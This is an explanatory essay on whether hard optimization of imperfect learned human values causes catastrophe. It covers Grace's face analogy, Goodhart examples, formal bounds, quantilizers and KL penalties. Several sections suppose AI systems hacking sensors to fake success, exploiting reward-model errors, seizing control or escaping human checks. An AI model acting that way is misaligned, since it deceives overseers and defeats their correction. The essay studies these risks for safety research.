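# Does strong optimization break approximately learned human values?

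## The face analogy and the objection to it

AI developers increasingly build systems that learn from examples what people want, because nobody has managed to write it down. What they learn is approximately right at best. AI safety researchers disagree about whether that is good enough once a very capable system searches for whatever its learned standard rates most highly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) used human faces as an example. Image models could by then produce portraits that many people could not tell from photographs, and she suggested that AI might learn human values about as well. Critics answered that the image a model scores as most face-like is not a face.

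In this dispute, the true objective is what people actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy is the learned or written stand-in that a system optimizes. The two can diverge under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a hospital that rewards managers for short waiting lists may get short lists because staff delay adding names.

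The pessimistic position predates the current generation of AI. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that unless the goals steering the future inherit human morals in reliable detail, the future will contain almost nothing of worth. In his best-known example, a mind holds nearly everything humans value but lacks their dislike of repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky expected this because he considered the human appetite for novelty a quirk of evolution. Most possible maximizers would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. In a second example, a mind pursues the feeling of discovery or of love without any real discovery or lover. In a third, a mind makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he was unsure this is possible. "A single blow and all value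 shatters," he wrote, adding that only some blows would do this.

Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, thought "fragile" was a strange word for this. The examples show that value is lost when a whole component is set to zero, but they imply little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet image models don't leave out noses. Grace included eight portraits, without cherry-picking, from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows a computer-generated face on each visit. She reported that almost none of the site's faces have anything blatantly wrong with their shape. She had once seen one made of neon green goo, and guessed that developers could make such failures very rare if they wanted to. A person writing down human values from memory leaves out boredom, much as a child drawing a face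 from memory leaves out the nose, and Grace suspected that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009.

The analogy supports a broader argument of hers. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so some values close to but different from one's own must be tolerable. The question is then how far from the target training lands, and how far is too far. She expected the distance to be small, provided that training did not produce a system merely pretending to share human goals. More data shrinks the distance, and humans also seem to learn their values partly from examples. She still worried about AI. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she recalled a rough estimate of a 19% chance that the world would be destroyed, and thought her estimate might since have risen.

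Her reply works better against Yudkowsky's examples than against his thesis. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (Winter Cross, 2026) points out that the examples all leave out an entire dimension of value, while the thesis covers any unreliable inheritance of human values. The broad reading is now the usual one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines fragility to mean that if we modify an accurate description of human values and optimize the world for the modified version, the result will be worthless by the original. The face analogy leaves out the optimization, because a website that produces portraits at random does not optimize anything.

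Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, pointed to that gap when he replied to this part of Grace's post on Twitter. He wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, he granted that AIs can figure out what a face is, but said that if you asked one for the most face-like thing possible, a human would not find the result very face-like. He called this one objection among many. Another was whether anyone can aim an AI at a human concept at all. That is a separate question, because knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it.

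### Three meanings of "most face-like"

Readers of the exchange disagreed about which image Soares meant, partly because they confused two kinds of model. A generator produces new examples resembling its training data, while a classifier scores how well an input fits a category, such as "face".

The portraits on Grace's website come from a StyleGAN-family generator, which turns a list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. During training, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the site uses only the generator and feeds it new random numbers. Each portrait is therefore a typical sample, and Grace's evidence consists entirely of such samples.

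One commenter thought a machine-learning researcher would take "the faciest possible thing" to mean the generator's most probable output. To produce it, the commenter set each of the generator's random inputs to zero, the peak of its bell curve, instead of drawing it at random. With StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of the design, this gave a normal human face.

Another commenter had a technical quibble. The most probable input need not yield the most probable image, because a generator can squeeze one region of its input space into a small set of images and stretch another over many. For a generator that can run backwards, the relation is

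log p(image) = log p(input) − log |det J|,

where J is the matrix of the generator's slopes at that input and its determinant measures the local stretching. Setting the inputs to zero maximizes the first term and ignores the second. The commenter expected a normal face even after the correction, but wanted somebody to check.

The score-maximizing image comes from a different procedure, which searches the space of all possible images for the one that a classifier gives the highest "face" score. Nothing in the search favours images that resemble photographs. The training pictures cover a tiny part of the space, and the classifier has to extrapolate everywhere else, so the search moves towards images whose extrapolated scores are too high. It tends to find an adversarial example, which is an input built to make a model give a confident wrong answer. One commenter, who admitted to not having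 tried it, predicted that the result would be at least as inhuman as the pictures from DeepDream, an earlier program that altered images to strengthen a classifier's response.

Soares's phrase "maximally-facelike" describes only the score-maximizing image, not the other two. The normal face from StyleGAN2-ADA does not refute his objection, because a generator produced it without pushing any classifier score close to its maximum. His objection also does not count against Grace's eight portraits.

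### Why critics look at the highest score

The critics prefer this test because they think a learned model of human values would be used to compare options and pick a good one. A face generator turns random numbers into pictures, whereas a value function takes a description of a possible future and returns a number. A commenter on the critics' side used essays to show the difference. The most probable essay, according to a model of human writing, is one word long, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. Somebody who wants a really good essay has no use for that. They need a reliable way to tell good essays from bad ones, including essays unlike any they have read.

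The critics want accuracy where the scores are highest, because a search ends up there. How much this matters depends on how hard a system searches for options that score highly on the proxy, which is called optimization pressure. Cross and colleagues represent this pressure with a number, k. In one version of their model, every outcome x starts with a probability p(x). Optimizing for a score g multiplies each probability by e^(k·g(x)), then rescales them all so that they sum to one. At k = 0, the probabilities don't change. As k grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outcome.

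Their illustration is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches as two trains approach. People would like both trains to go straight, dislike needless turns, and want above all to avoid both trains turning, which causes a crash. The proxy agrees with them about every outcome except the crash. With equal starting chances, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | True objective | Proxy | Probability at k = 0 | At k = 10 | At k = 50 |
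|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | about 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |

The expected value to people falls from 0.5 to about 0.26 and then to less than 0.01, although the proxy is right about three outcomes in four and never changes. The example is contrived. If the proxy's one mistake had been to score "only train 1 turns" at 0.3, strong optimization would have settled on both trains going straight, and nobody would have noticed the error. Strong optimization ruins the outcome when a mistake puts something terrible at the top of the ranking. Grace's distance between learned and true values does not reflect where the mistakes lie. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein criticized this weakness in a longer response to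 her post.

Chatbot training has the same structure as the critics' version of the face test. Developers collect human judgments about which of two replies is better and use them to train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores more highly. The reward model is the proxy, and it functions far more like a classifier than a generator.

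One commenter compared face generation to actor-critic methods, a family of training techniques in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The generator corresponds to the actor and the discriminator to the critic. The critic can correct its mistakes while it receives new labels, but once the labels stop, it stops learning, and the actor can find behaviour that exploits the mistakes that remain. The commenter predicted that a generator would likewise start producing strange faces if it kept training after the discriminator was frozen. This was a guess, but it affects how to interpret the website's faces, because their generator was trained against a discriminator that kept learning throughout.

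Developers have a partial remedy for a reward model that has stopped learning. They penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from the model it started as, and they measure the drift by KL divergence. This is the average, over the outputs the trained system produces, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and it is measured in nats. A chatbot that always gives a reply its starting model would have given once in a thousand tries has moved ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Keeping the divergence small keeps the search among outputs that the starting model might plausibly have produced, where the reward model is more likely to be right.

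### What Grace was claiming

Grace's defenders thought the critics had refuted a claim she never made. One commenter pointed out that Grace claims learned models of complicated things do not leave out an important part, though one might have feared they would for faces or for values. Her post makes no claim, the commenter noted, about whether discriminators or face classifiers can withstand an adversary. The commenter argued that the record of machine learning supports Grace's claim well, even though robust classifiers remain very hard to build. The commenter also did not find it obvious that alignment requires a training signal able to resist an arbitrarily capable adversary, since a system might, for example, sample good options instead of searching for the highest-scoring one.

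Humans might not pass Soares's test either. A commenter guessed that an image tuned to excite one person's face-detecting circuitry as much as possible would also look "pretty eldritch". If so, failing the test does not show that a machine's concept of a face is worse than a person's, but it would suggest that human judgment is also risky to optimize against.

I find the narrow claim about omissions hard to dispute for faces.

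The analogy is shakier for values, for a reason Ronny Fernandez raised in the same discussion. People recognize faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognizing good futures. Anyone can check Grace's eight portraits at a glance, but a plan for the world may look wonderful to the people judging it, and to a model that learned from their judgments, and still be awful.

The hosts of Hear This Idea put the "maximally facelike" objection to Grace. She said she had not thought it through and was somewhat confused about its relevance, because if the maximized output looks nothing like what people wanted and some other output does, surely they will use the other one. One of the hosts replied that people can do this while they can still check what a system produces and keep the sensible uses, but that a system powerful enough to escape might maximize on its own. Grace said this version made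 more sense to her, and agreed that a shift from people choosing the outputs to a system maximizing on its own would be concerning.

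## The case that strong optimization ruins approximately right values

Some small errors really are harmless, and Jenner and Treutlein conceded this in their response to Grace. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε in any state of the world. Let U be the true objective and U′ the proxy, and let a be the state with the highest proxy score and b the state people would like best. Then

U(a) ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

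The middle step holds because a has the highest proxy score, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best possible outcome, however hard the system searches. If true values run from 0 to 100 and the proxy is always within one point of them, a perfect maximizer gets within two points of the best possible outcome.

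This guarantee requires the proxy to be close everywhere. Developers usually measure error as an average over examples that resemble the training data, and that average can be tiny even if the proxy is badly wrong in a few states. For example, suppose there are a million states, each worth between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them all correctly except for one state worth 0, which it scores as 10. The average error is 0.00001. A system that picks a state at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the bad one, but a system that searches every state and picks the highest-scoring one will always pick it, because no other state scores above 1.

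In a partial search, the chance of choosing the overrated bad state rises with the number of states examined. If a system draws states at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that scores highest, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing the bad state after 1,000 draws, about 10% after 100,000 and over 99% after five million. The example assumes that the system can bring that state about.

Jenner and Treutlein expected learned values to have errors of this rare, large kind. A model trained on human feedback might be right about situations that people easily understand, yet give a high score to one in which an AI has hacked every sensor so that all seems well. Grace had pointed out that people's values differ and that this is tolerable. Jenner and Treutlein thought those differences were closer to the harmless kind, because presumably everyone would dislike the sensor hacking if they knew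 about it.

They also explained why a search would go beyond familiar examples. A face generator only has to produce more of what it was trained on, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance for a system to imitate. A system that reliably achieves something all of humanity has failed to achieve must find a method that people have not found. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to search for high scores, which is the procedure Soares had in mind.

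### Variables that the proxy leaves out

Large errors can also follow from what a proxy omits. Stuart Russell (2014) argued this in *Of myths and moonshine*, a reply on Edge.org to Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only some of them, he wrote, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may intensely dislike the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

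Suppose a clinic has ten hours a day to divide between seeing patients (x) and following up on their test results (y), so x + y = 10. The true value of its work is √(xy), which is zero if either task gets no time. The proxy counts only x.

| Hours seeing patients (the proxy) | Hours on test results | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

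From x = 1 to x = 5, the true objective rises with the proxy, so anyone who tested the proxy in that range would find that it ranked every pair of schedules correctly. Overoptimization is the range beyond x = 5, where pushing the proxy higher lowers the true objective. The tenth hour lowers the clinic's true objective by 3 points, while the four hours before it lower it by 2 points in total.

Nobody knows where the world is on curves like this one. A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's response noted that companies and states already outwit individuals, yet individuals live far better than people did in the Stone Age. Someone replied that optimizing today's proxies harder may still be helping, but could start to do harm once we optimize them much more.

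Follow-up suffers in the clinic only because it shares a ten-hour day with patient hours. Omitted variables go to extremes only when something links them to the optimized ones. For a similar reason, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought Russell's claim was not obviously true. In his example, an AI that wants to produce 15 widgets can make the existing process more efficient and leave everything else alone. An AI that wants 10,000 would benefit from dominating the world's widget industry. The more unusual the target, the more an AI gains from controlling the rest of the world.

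Armstrong did not conclude that modest targets are safe. Suppose random events disturb the number of widgets, v, and the AI's reward is −(v − 15)². Its expected reward is then

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Once average production is 15, the AI can score higher only by reducing the variance. It might build excess capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could interfere.

An early example of Russell's point comes from Bill Hibbard's suggestion to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, recalls replying that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal rewards the number of smiles and ignores their size, so with limited matter, the AI scores higher by making each one smaller. A weaker AI could make people smile only in ordinary ways, so it would seem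 to work as intended until it gained new options. Yudkowsky also expected patches to fail, because if a designer forbids one extreme solution, the new maximum is likely to be another extreme. For example, an AI told to fill a cauldron without moving more than 50 kilograms might build other machines to carry the water, and still flood the room.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's point. In its model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. An AI maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy.

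The minimum might be tolerable, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which the result is disastrous. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the AI uses.

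The theorem depends on the compactness condition. If the true value were x + y, an AI could shift any amount from y to x and nobody would lose anything. With diminishing returns, each extra unit of x is worth less than the one before, so the trade is no longer one for one. The theorem therefore covers many realistic goals, but not every conceivable one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the result with a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of their engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could choose.

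The result also depends on the AI optimizing a fixed proxy without restrictions or further human input. If the AI holds every ignored attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. If people can keep changing the proxy, they can direct the AI to whichever attributes currently matter most. This guarantees some improvement, provided that the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state in the model, but the paper acknowledges that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard.

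Grace has a good answer to these arguments. They all concern proxies that leave something out, and her point about noses was that learned models don't leave things out. Yudkowsky himself lists an AI that cares about everything people value as one way to avoid the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover a proxy that includes every attribute but weighs each slightly wrongly. To rule out such a proxy, the critics need the rare-error argument or a reason to think the training data are wrong.

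### Errors in the judgments themselves

One such reason is Fernandez's objection that people recognize faces far better than they recognize good futures. The error in a learned proxy has two parts: the gap between the model and human judgment, and the gap between human judgment and what people actually want. More data shrinks the first gap, which is nearly all the error for faces, because a picture that looks like a face to everybody is a picture of a face. But for plans, the gap between judgment and what people want remains, however much data there is.

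Jenner and Treutlein argued that even a model that perfectly predicted how people would answer every possible comparison would not be safe to optimize. If people cannot tell a safe world from one with hacked sensors, their answers will not distinguish the two, and neither will a model that learned from those answers. An AI that searches for the best-looking outcome then has no reason to prefer a real success to a convincing fake, and the fake may be easier to produce.

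This kind of error is also harder to notice. One of the two wrote in a later comment that when an AI has seen too few examples, people can more easily see that something is wrong and avoid deploying it. They don't get that warning when the AI's mistakes match their own. I think the face analogy is weakest against this objection, because it depends on human judges being reliable.

### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

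Even with honest and competent judges, a designer can convey only limited information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much would be enough. In their model, each possible outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer conveys some information about these rewards, and the AI gets a proxy reward from it. The AI then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the AI reached them.

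To define a catastrophe, they compared two kinds of ignorance. An AI that knows nothing about the world or human wishes does little harm. A humanoid robot running an untrained network, for example, will fall over and lie there. The best expected value such an AI can achieve is V₀. An AI that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary reward may rearrange everything into a form nobody wants. The best expected value in that case is V̄, which they take to be close to zero and well below V₀. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these values.

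In another paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define catastrophe differently. They compare two values. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI, and the orthogonal value comes from a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences. Performance is η-catastrophic if it falls below the baseline by at least a fraction η of the difference between the two. In one toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with a square that people seek and another that they avoid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

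The paper's more intuitive example is Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. An AI replaces a city that a player spent a long time building with random blocks or empty air. The player loses everything they built, though a malicious AI might have done worse by making the city they would most hate. A robot that knocks over a vase, by contrast, does harm without causing a catastrophe.

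The main theorem of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* puts a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a probability that a fully informed AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. The quantity σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the AI pursues an arbitrary reward.

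D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the chosen outcome may turn out to be impossible, so a designer who does not know the environment in advance needs a long list of alternatives. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. At that value of D, if even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the proxy must contain about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, so a designer using only such choices would need at least 4 billion of them.

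Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an AI that maintains a company's software. They say specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. This reading of the theorem seems too pessimistic to me. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and if one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long its full description. Developers also train language models on enormous amounts of human text, which contains some information about what people value. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or individually very hard to attain.

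### Whether generalization weakens the bound

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This rules out the kind of generalization Grace's analogy is about. If knowing which pictures show faces gave no information about other pictures, no model could recognize a face it had not seen before. Marklund and colleagues call the assumption a limitation and partly address it with a second theorem.

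That theorem sorts outcomes into groups with the same true reward. The AI generalizes perfectly within a group but learns nothing about one group from another. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable group. Groups are generally easier to reach than single outcomes, so the bound tends to be weaker. The paper argues that it may not weaken much. If each policy's result is certain, and the outcomes in each group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, then a group is exactly as hard to reach as any one of its members.

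The argument depends mostly on that condition. Suppose instead that a group contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, so the factor 1/p falls from a billion to about 1.6, and the requirement in the earlier example falls from 4 billion bits to about 6. A broad concept such as "nobody gets hurt" covers vastly different outcomes, and in most environments some of them will be attainable. If AI can learn concepts that broad, the bound is a very small requirement.

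The critics can reply that the second theorem also favors Grace's argument, because it assumes no mistakes within a group. A real classifier generalizes well to ordinary faces but still makes rare errors that a search can find. The outcome then depends on how reliable learned concepts are under a search, which the bound does not settle. The model also fixes the proxy before the AI learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an AI to do better if it keeps asking people what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar benefit when people can change the proxy.

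### Goldilocks' Law

Their remaining theorem concerns less capable optimizers. They start with the policies that do best for an AI that knows nothing, and give each an equal probability. The AI then chooses new probabilities to maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting probabilities).

The number λ is the optimization pressure and works like k in the railway example. The KL term is the same kind of penalty developers use to keep a chatbot close to its starting model.

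Marklund and colleagues proved that for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ achieve more than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law because the pressure must be high enough to gain something but low enough to avoid catastrophe. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value, since otherwise favouring one over another would gain nothing.

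The theorem guarantees only that a suitable pair of proxy and pressure exists, not that gentle optimization of any given proxy will help. It gives no way to find the right pressure for a proxy developers already have, and the improvement could be minute. But it does show that a proxy with far too little information to survive full optimization can still be useful.

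## The case that mild optimization avoids the failure

The critics assume that a capable AI will search for whatever its proxy scores highest. Mild optimization means looking for a good option without trying to find the highest-scoring one. Its defenders think an approximately right proxy can be good enough for a mildly optimizing AI, though they disagree about how to build such an AI.

### Sampling good plans

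By 2022, diffusion models had largely replaced the kind of generator behind Grace's portraits for making pictures on request. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise in small steps, while a second model steers each step towards the user's description. The result is roughly a random draw from the realistic pictures that fit the description. One commenter in the 2022 discussion argued that such a system never produces Soares's inhuman face, however much computing power it uses, because extra computing power makes its pictures more realistic rather than more face-like.

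The commenter thought an AI could plan in the same way. One model would learn what plausible courses of events look like, and a discriminator would judge how good each one is. The planner would then draw from

P(plan | good) ∝ P(plan) × P(good | plan).

The first factor keeps plans plausible and the second favours good ones. This planner could still fail in a different way if its discriminator were too weak, by doing the equivalent of returning a realistic picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. The commenter's remedy was to keep improving the discriminator along with the generator.

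A critic replied that staying close to typical examples works by sacrificing quality. It sacrifices little quality for faces, which are common in collections of pictures. But the critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce a face that wasn't nightmarish, however one steered it. The critic also thought that most good futures would look strange to people today, so a planner that stays near familiar plans could not reach them.

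Suppose a discriminator accepts every good plan and one in a million bad plans. If one in a thousand typical plans is good, only about 0.1% of the accepted plans are bad, and sampling is fairly safe even where maximizing would not be. But if the task is so hard that only one in a billion typical plans is good, about 99.9% of the accepted plans are bad, and sampling no longer helps much.

The defender answered that the planner could retrain on plans it simulated itself, so that the range of plans it rates as plausible would gradually extend beyond what people have done. This would make good plans less rare in its samples, but it would also take the planner further from the examples on which anyone had checked the discriminator. The defender reported a similar trade-off in diffusion planners, where giving the discriminator more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

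### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the idea that an AI searches for whatever most strongly activates its values. People don't do this. For example, someone who wants a good relationship doesn't look for whoever would most strongly trigger their concept of a good partner.

Turner compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first child cares only about how she evaluates their behaviour. As this child gets cleverer, they can find more ways to impress her without working, so her judgment has to be right about every plan the child can imagine. The second child cares about working hard and gains nothing by deceiving her, so her judgment doesn't have to be hard to fool.

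On this view, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions. A person who loves candy has thousands of them, such as reaching for candy when they see it, and would still love candy if a few disappeared. Turner also expected an AI that can think about its own thinking to protect its judgment. If it wanted diamonds and foresaw that a line of thought would trick it into overrating a plan, it would avoid it because being tricked leads to fewer diamonds. It would still make ordinary mistakes, as a researcher might reject a good project while in a bad mood. Turner thought such mistakes were far less dangerous than a deliberate search for the largest possible error.

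Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, questioned this distinction. Turner had sketched code for a diamond-seeking AI that considers five changes to its current plan, adopts one that it predicts will yield more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. To Shah, this looked like an ordinary search for high scores. Turner replied that the process generating the changes would have learned to find diamonds, so it would rarely produce an attack on the AI's own judgment. He admitted he had no satisfactory definition of the distinction.

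A more serious objection is that the AI protects its values as it understands them. Another commenter argued that if the AI's idea of a diamond differs from ours, it will see a clever way to make diamonds where we see a loophole. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles can make them without being fooled. Shah imagined a child who values challenging work, which is close to what the mother wanted. The child therefore takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

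Turner's argument rules out one source of large errors, an AI attacking its own judge, but it does not show that the remaining errors are small. He expected that some slight changes to an AI's values would alter its behaviour abruptly, and called this a key source of danger. He thought many other changes would make little difference, and he wanted to find out which were which.

### Quantilizers

Other researchers would put an explicit limit on the search. Cross and colleagues favour this because they doubt that testing a proxy before deployment is enough. In one of their models, the world has finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect. If a test allows a wrong score for even one outcome, some proxy can pass it and still lead to the worst outcome under full optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also calls for a limit, on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance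 when further optimization will start to do harm.

Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known limit on optimization, the quantilizer, at Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer first chooses a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. The AI ranks the actions by their expected proxy score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

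Apart from a small adjustment for ties at the cutoff, every action the AI keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a), summed over the actions kept,
≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a), summed over all actions.

The second sum is the expected harm of the base distribution, so the quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm on average. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

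With q = 0.01, the AI picks from the top 1% of actions. If one base action in a million is disastrous, the AI's risk of disaster is at most one in 10,000, and it is that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. The guarantee weakens as q falls. At q = 0.000001, the AI chooses a disastrous action every time if those actions rank highest.

*When to use quantilization* explains why Taylor chose this rule. If a rule makes some action 100 times as likely, and all the harm comes from that action, expected harm rises 100-fold. Without knowing which actions cause harm, nobody can guarantee a smaller increase for such a rule. Among all rules that make no action more than 100 times as likely, the 0.01-quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considered this result the important part of Taylor's work, because it suits designers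 who know a safe way to behave but almost nothing about the possible harms.

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is trustworthy, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but people sometimes build powerful optimizers. If one human plan in a thousand involved building a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer might build one up to one time in ten. MIRI thought a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer still has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

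Taylor's guarantee also assumes that actions can be much worse than the proxy indicates, but not much better. A quantilizer may discard actions with enormous benefits that the proxy misses. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. This is a serious restriction for an AI whose actions could affect the distant future.

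#### Repeated choices

Small risks add up over many decisions. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is about 63%, compared with about 1% for the base distribution.

A quantilizer can raise the risk much more when a harm depends on several choices together. Suppose a market crashes if a trader makes a certain unusual trade three days in a row, and a human trader makes it on a random 1% of days. The human would cause a crash in one three-day period in a million. If the proxy ranks that trade highest each day, a 0.01-quantilizer makes it every day and causes a crash every time. The risk of a crash is then a million times higher than with the human, even though each day's decision stayed within the 100-fold limit.

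The AI could instead apply the rule once, to whole three-day plans. The crash risk would again be at most one in 10,000, but the AI would get one of the top 1% of plans instead of a top-1% choice each day. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions, and represents the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward. For repeated games, this means assuming that the harm from one choice doesn't depend on the others, which is false for the three trades.

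#### Other bounded designs

Quantilization is a form of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A plain satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. Armstrong's widget example showed that modest targets can also give an AI reasons to seek control. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends formal results about power-seeking to quantilizers. Those results are about most possible goals, so they are weaker evidence about a goal that developers have trained to resemble human values.

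*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents designs meant to avoid utility functions altogether. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, propose risk-averse AIs for which each additional gain is worth less than the last. Such an AI can still maximize expected utility, but has less reason to gamble on an enormous gain. One of the Forethought researchers called training a quantilizer an open problem.

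For a chatbot's individual replies, developers can approximate a mild optimizer without further training by drawing 100 replies from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The chosen reply can be disastrous only if at least one of the 100 is, so the chance of a disaster is at most 100 times that of a single reply from the starting model. Doing the same for a year-long project would require a starting model that produces complete, safe plans for such projects.

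### Penalties for changing too much

The KL penalty in chatbot training is a looser limit than the one a quantilizer imposes. A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single output can become. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that increase, so a chatbot can make a few outputs vastly more likely with only a small penalty if it still rarely produces them.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true value plus an error, and proves that the penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns behave this way, with extreme gains and losses that are rare but not negligible.

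The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−t). In each row, the chatbot behaves as before except that it sometimes seeks out an output with an error above t. This always adds at least about 10 points to the average proxy score.

| Error above | How often | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
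| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the chatbot can get the same increase for almost no penalty by making its errors rarer and larger. Its other replies don't change, so its true value stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, by which they mean only that optimization achieves nothing. They don't claim that training must end this way, because other policies can score just as well.

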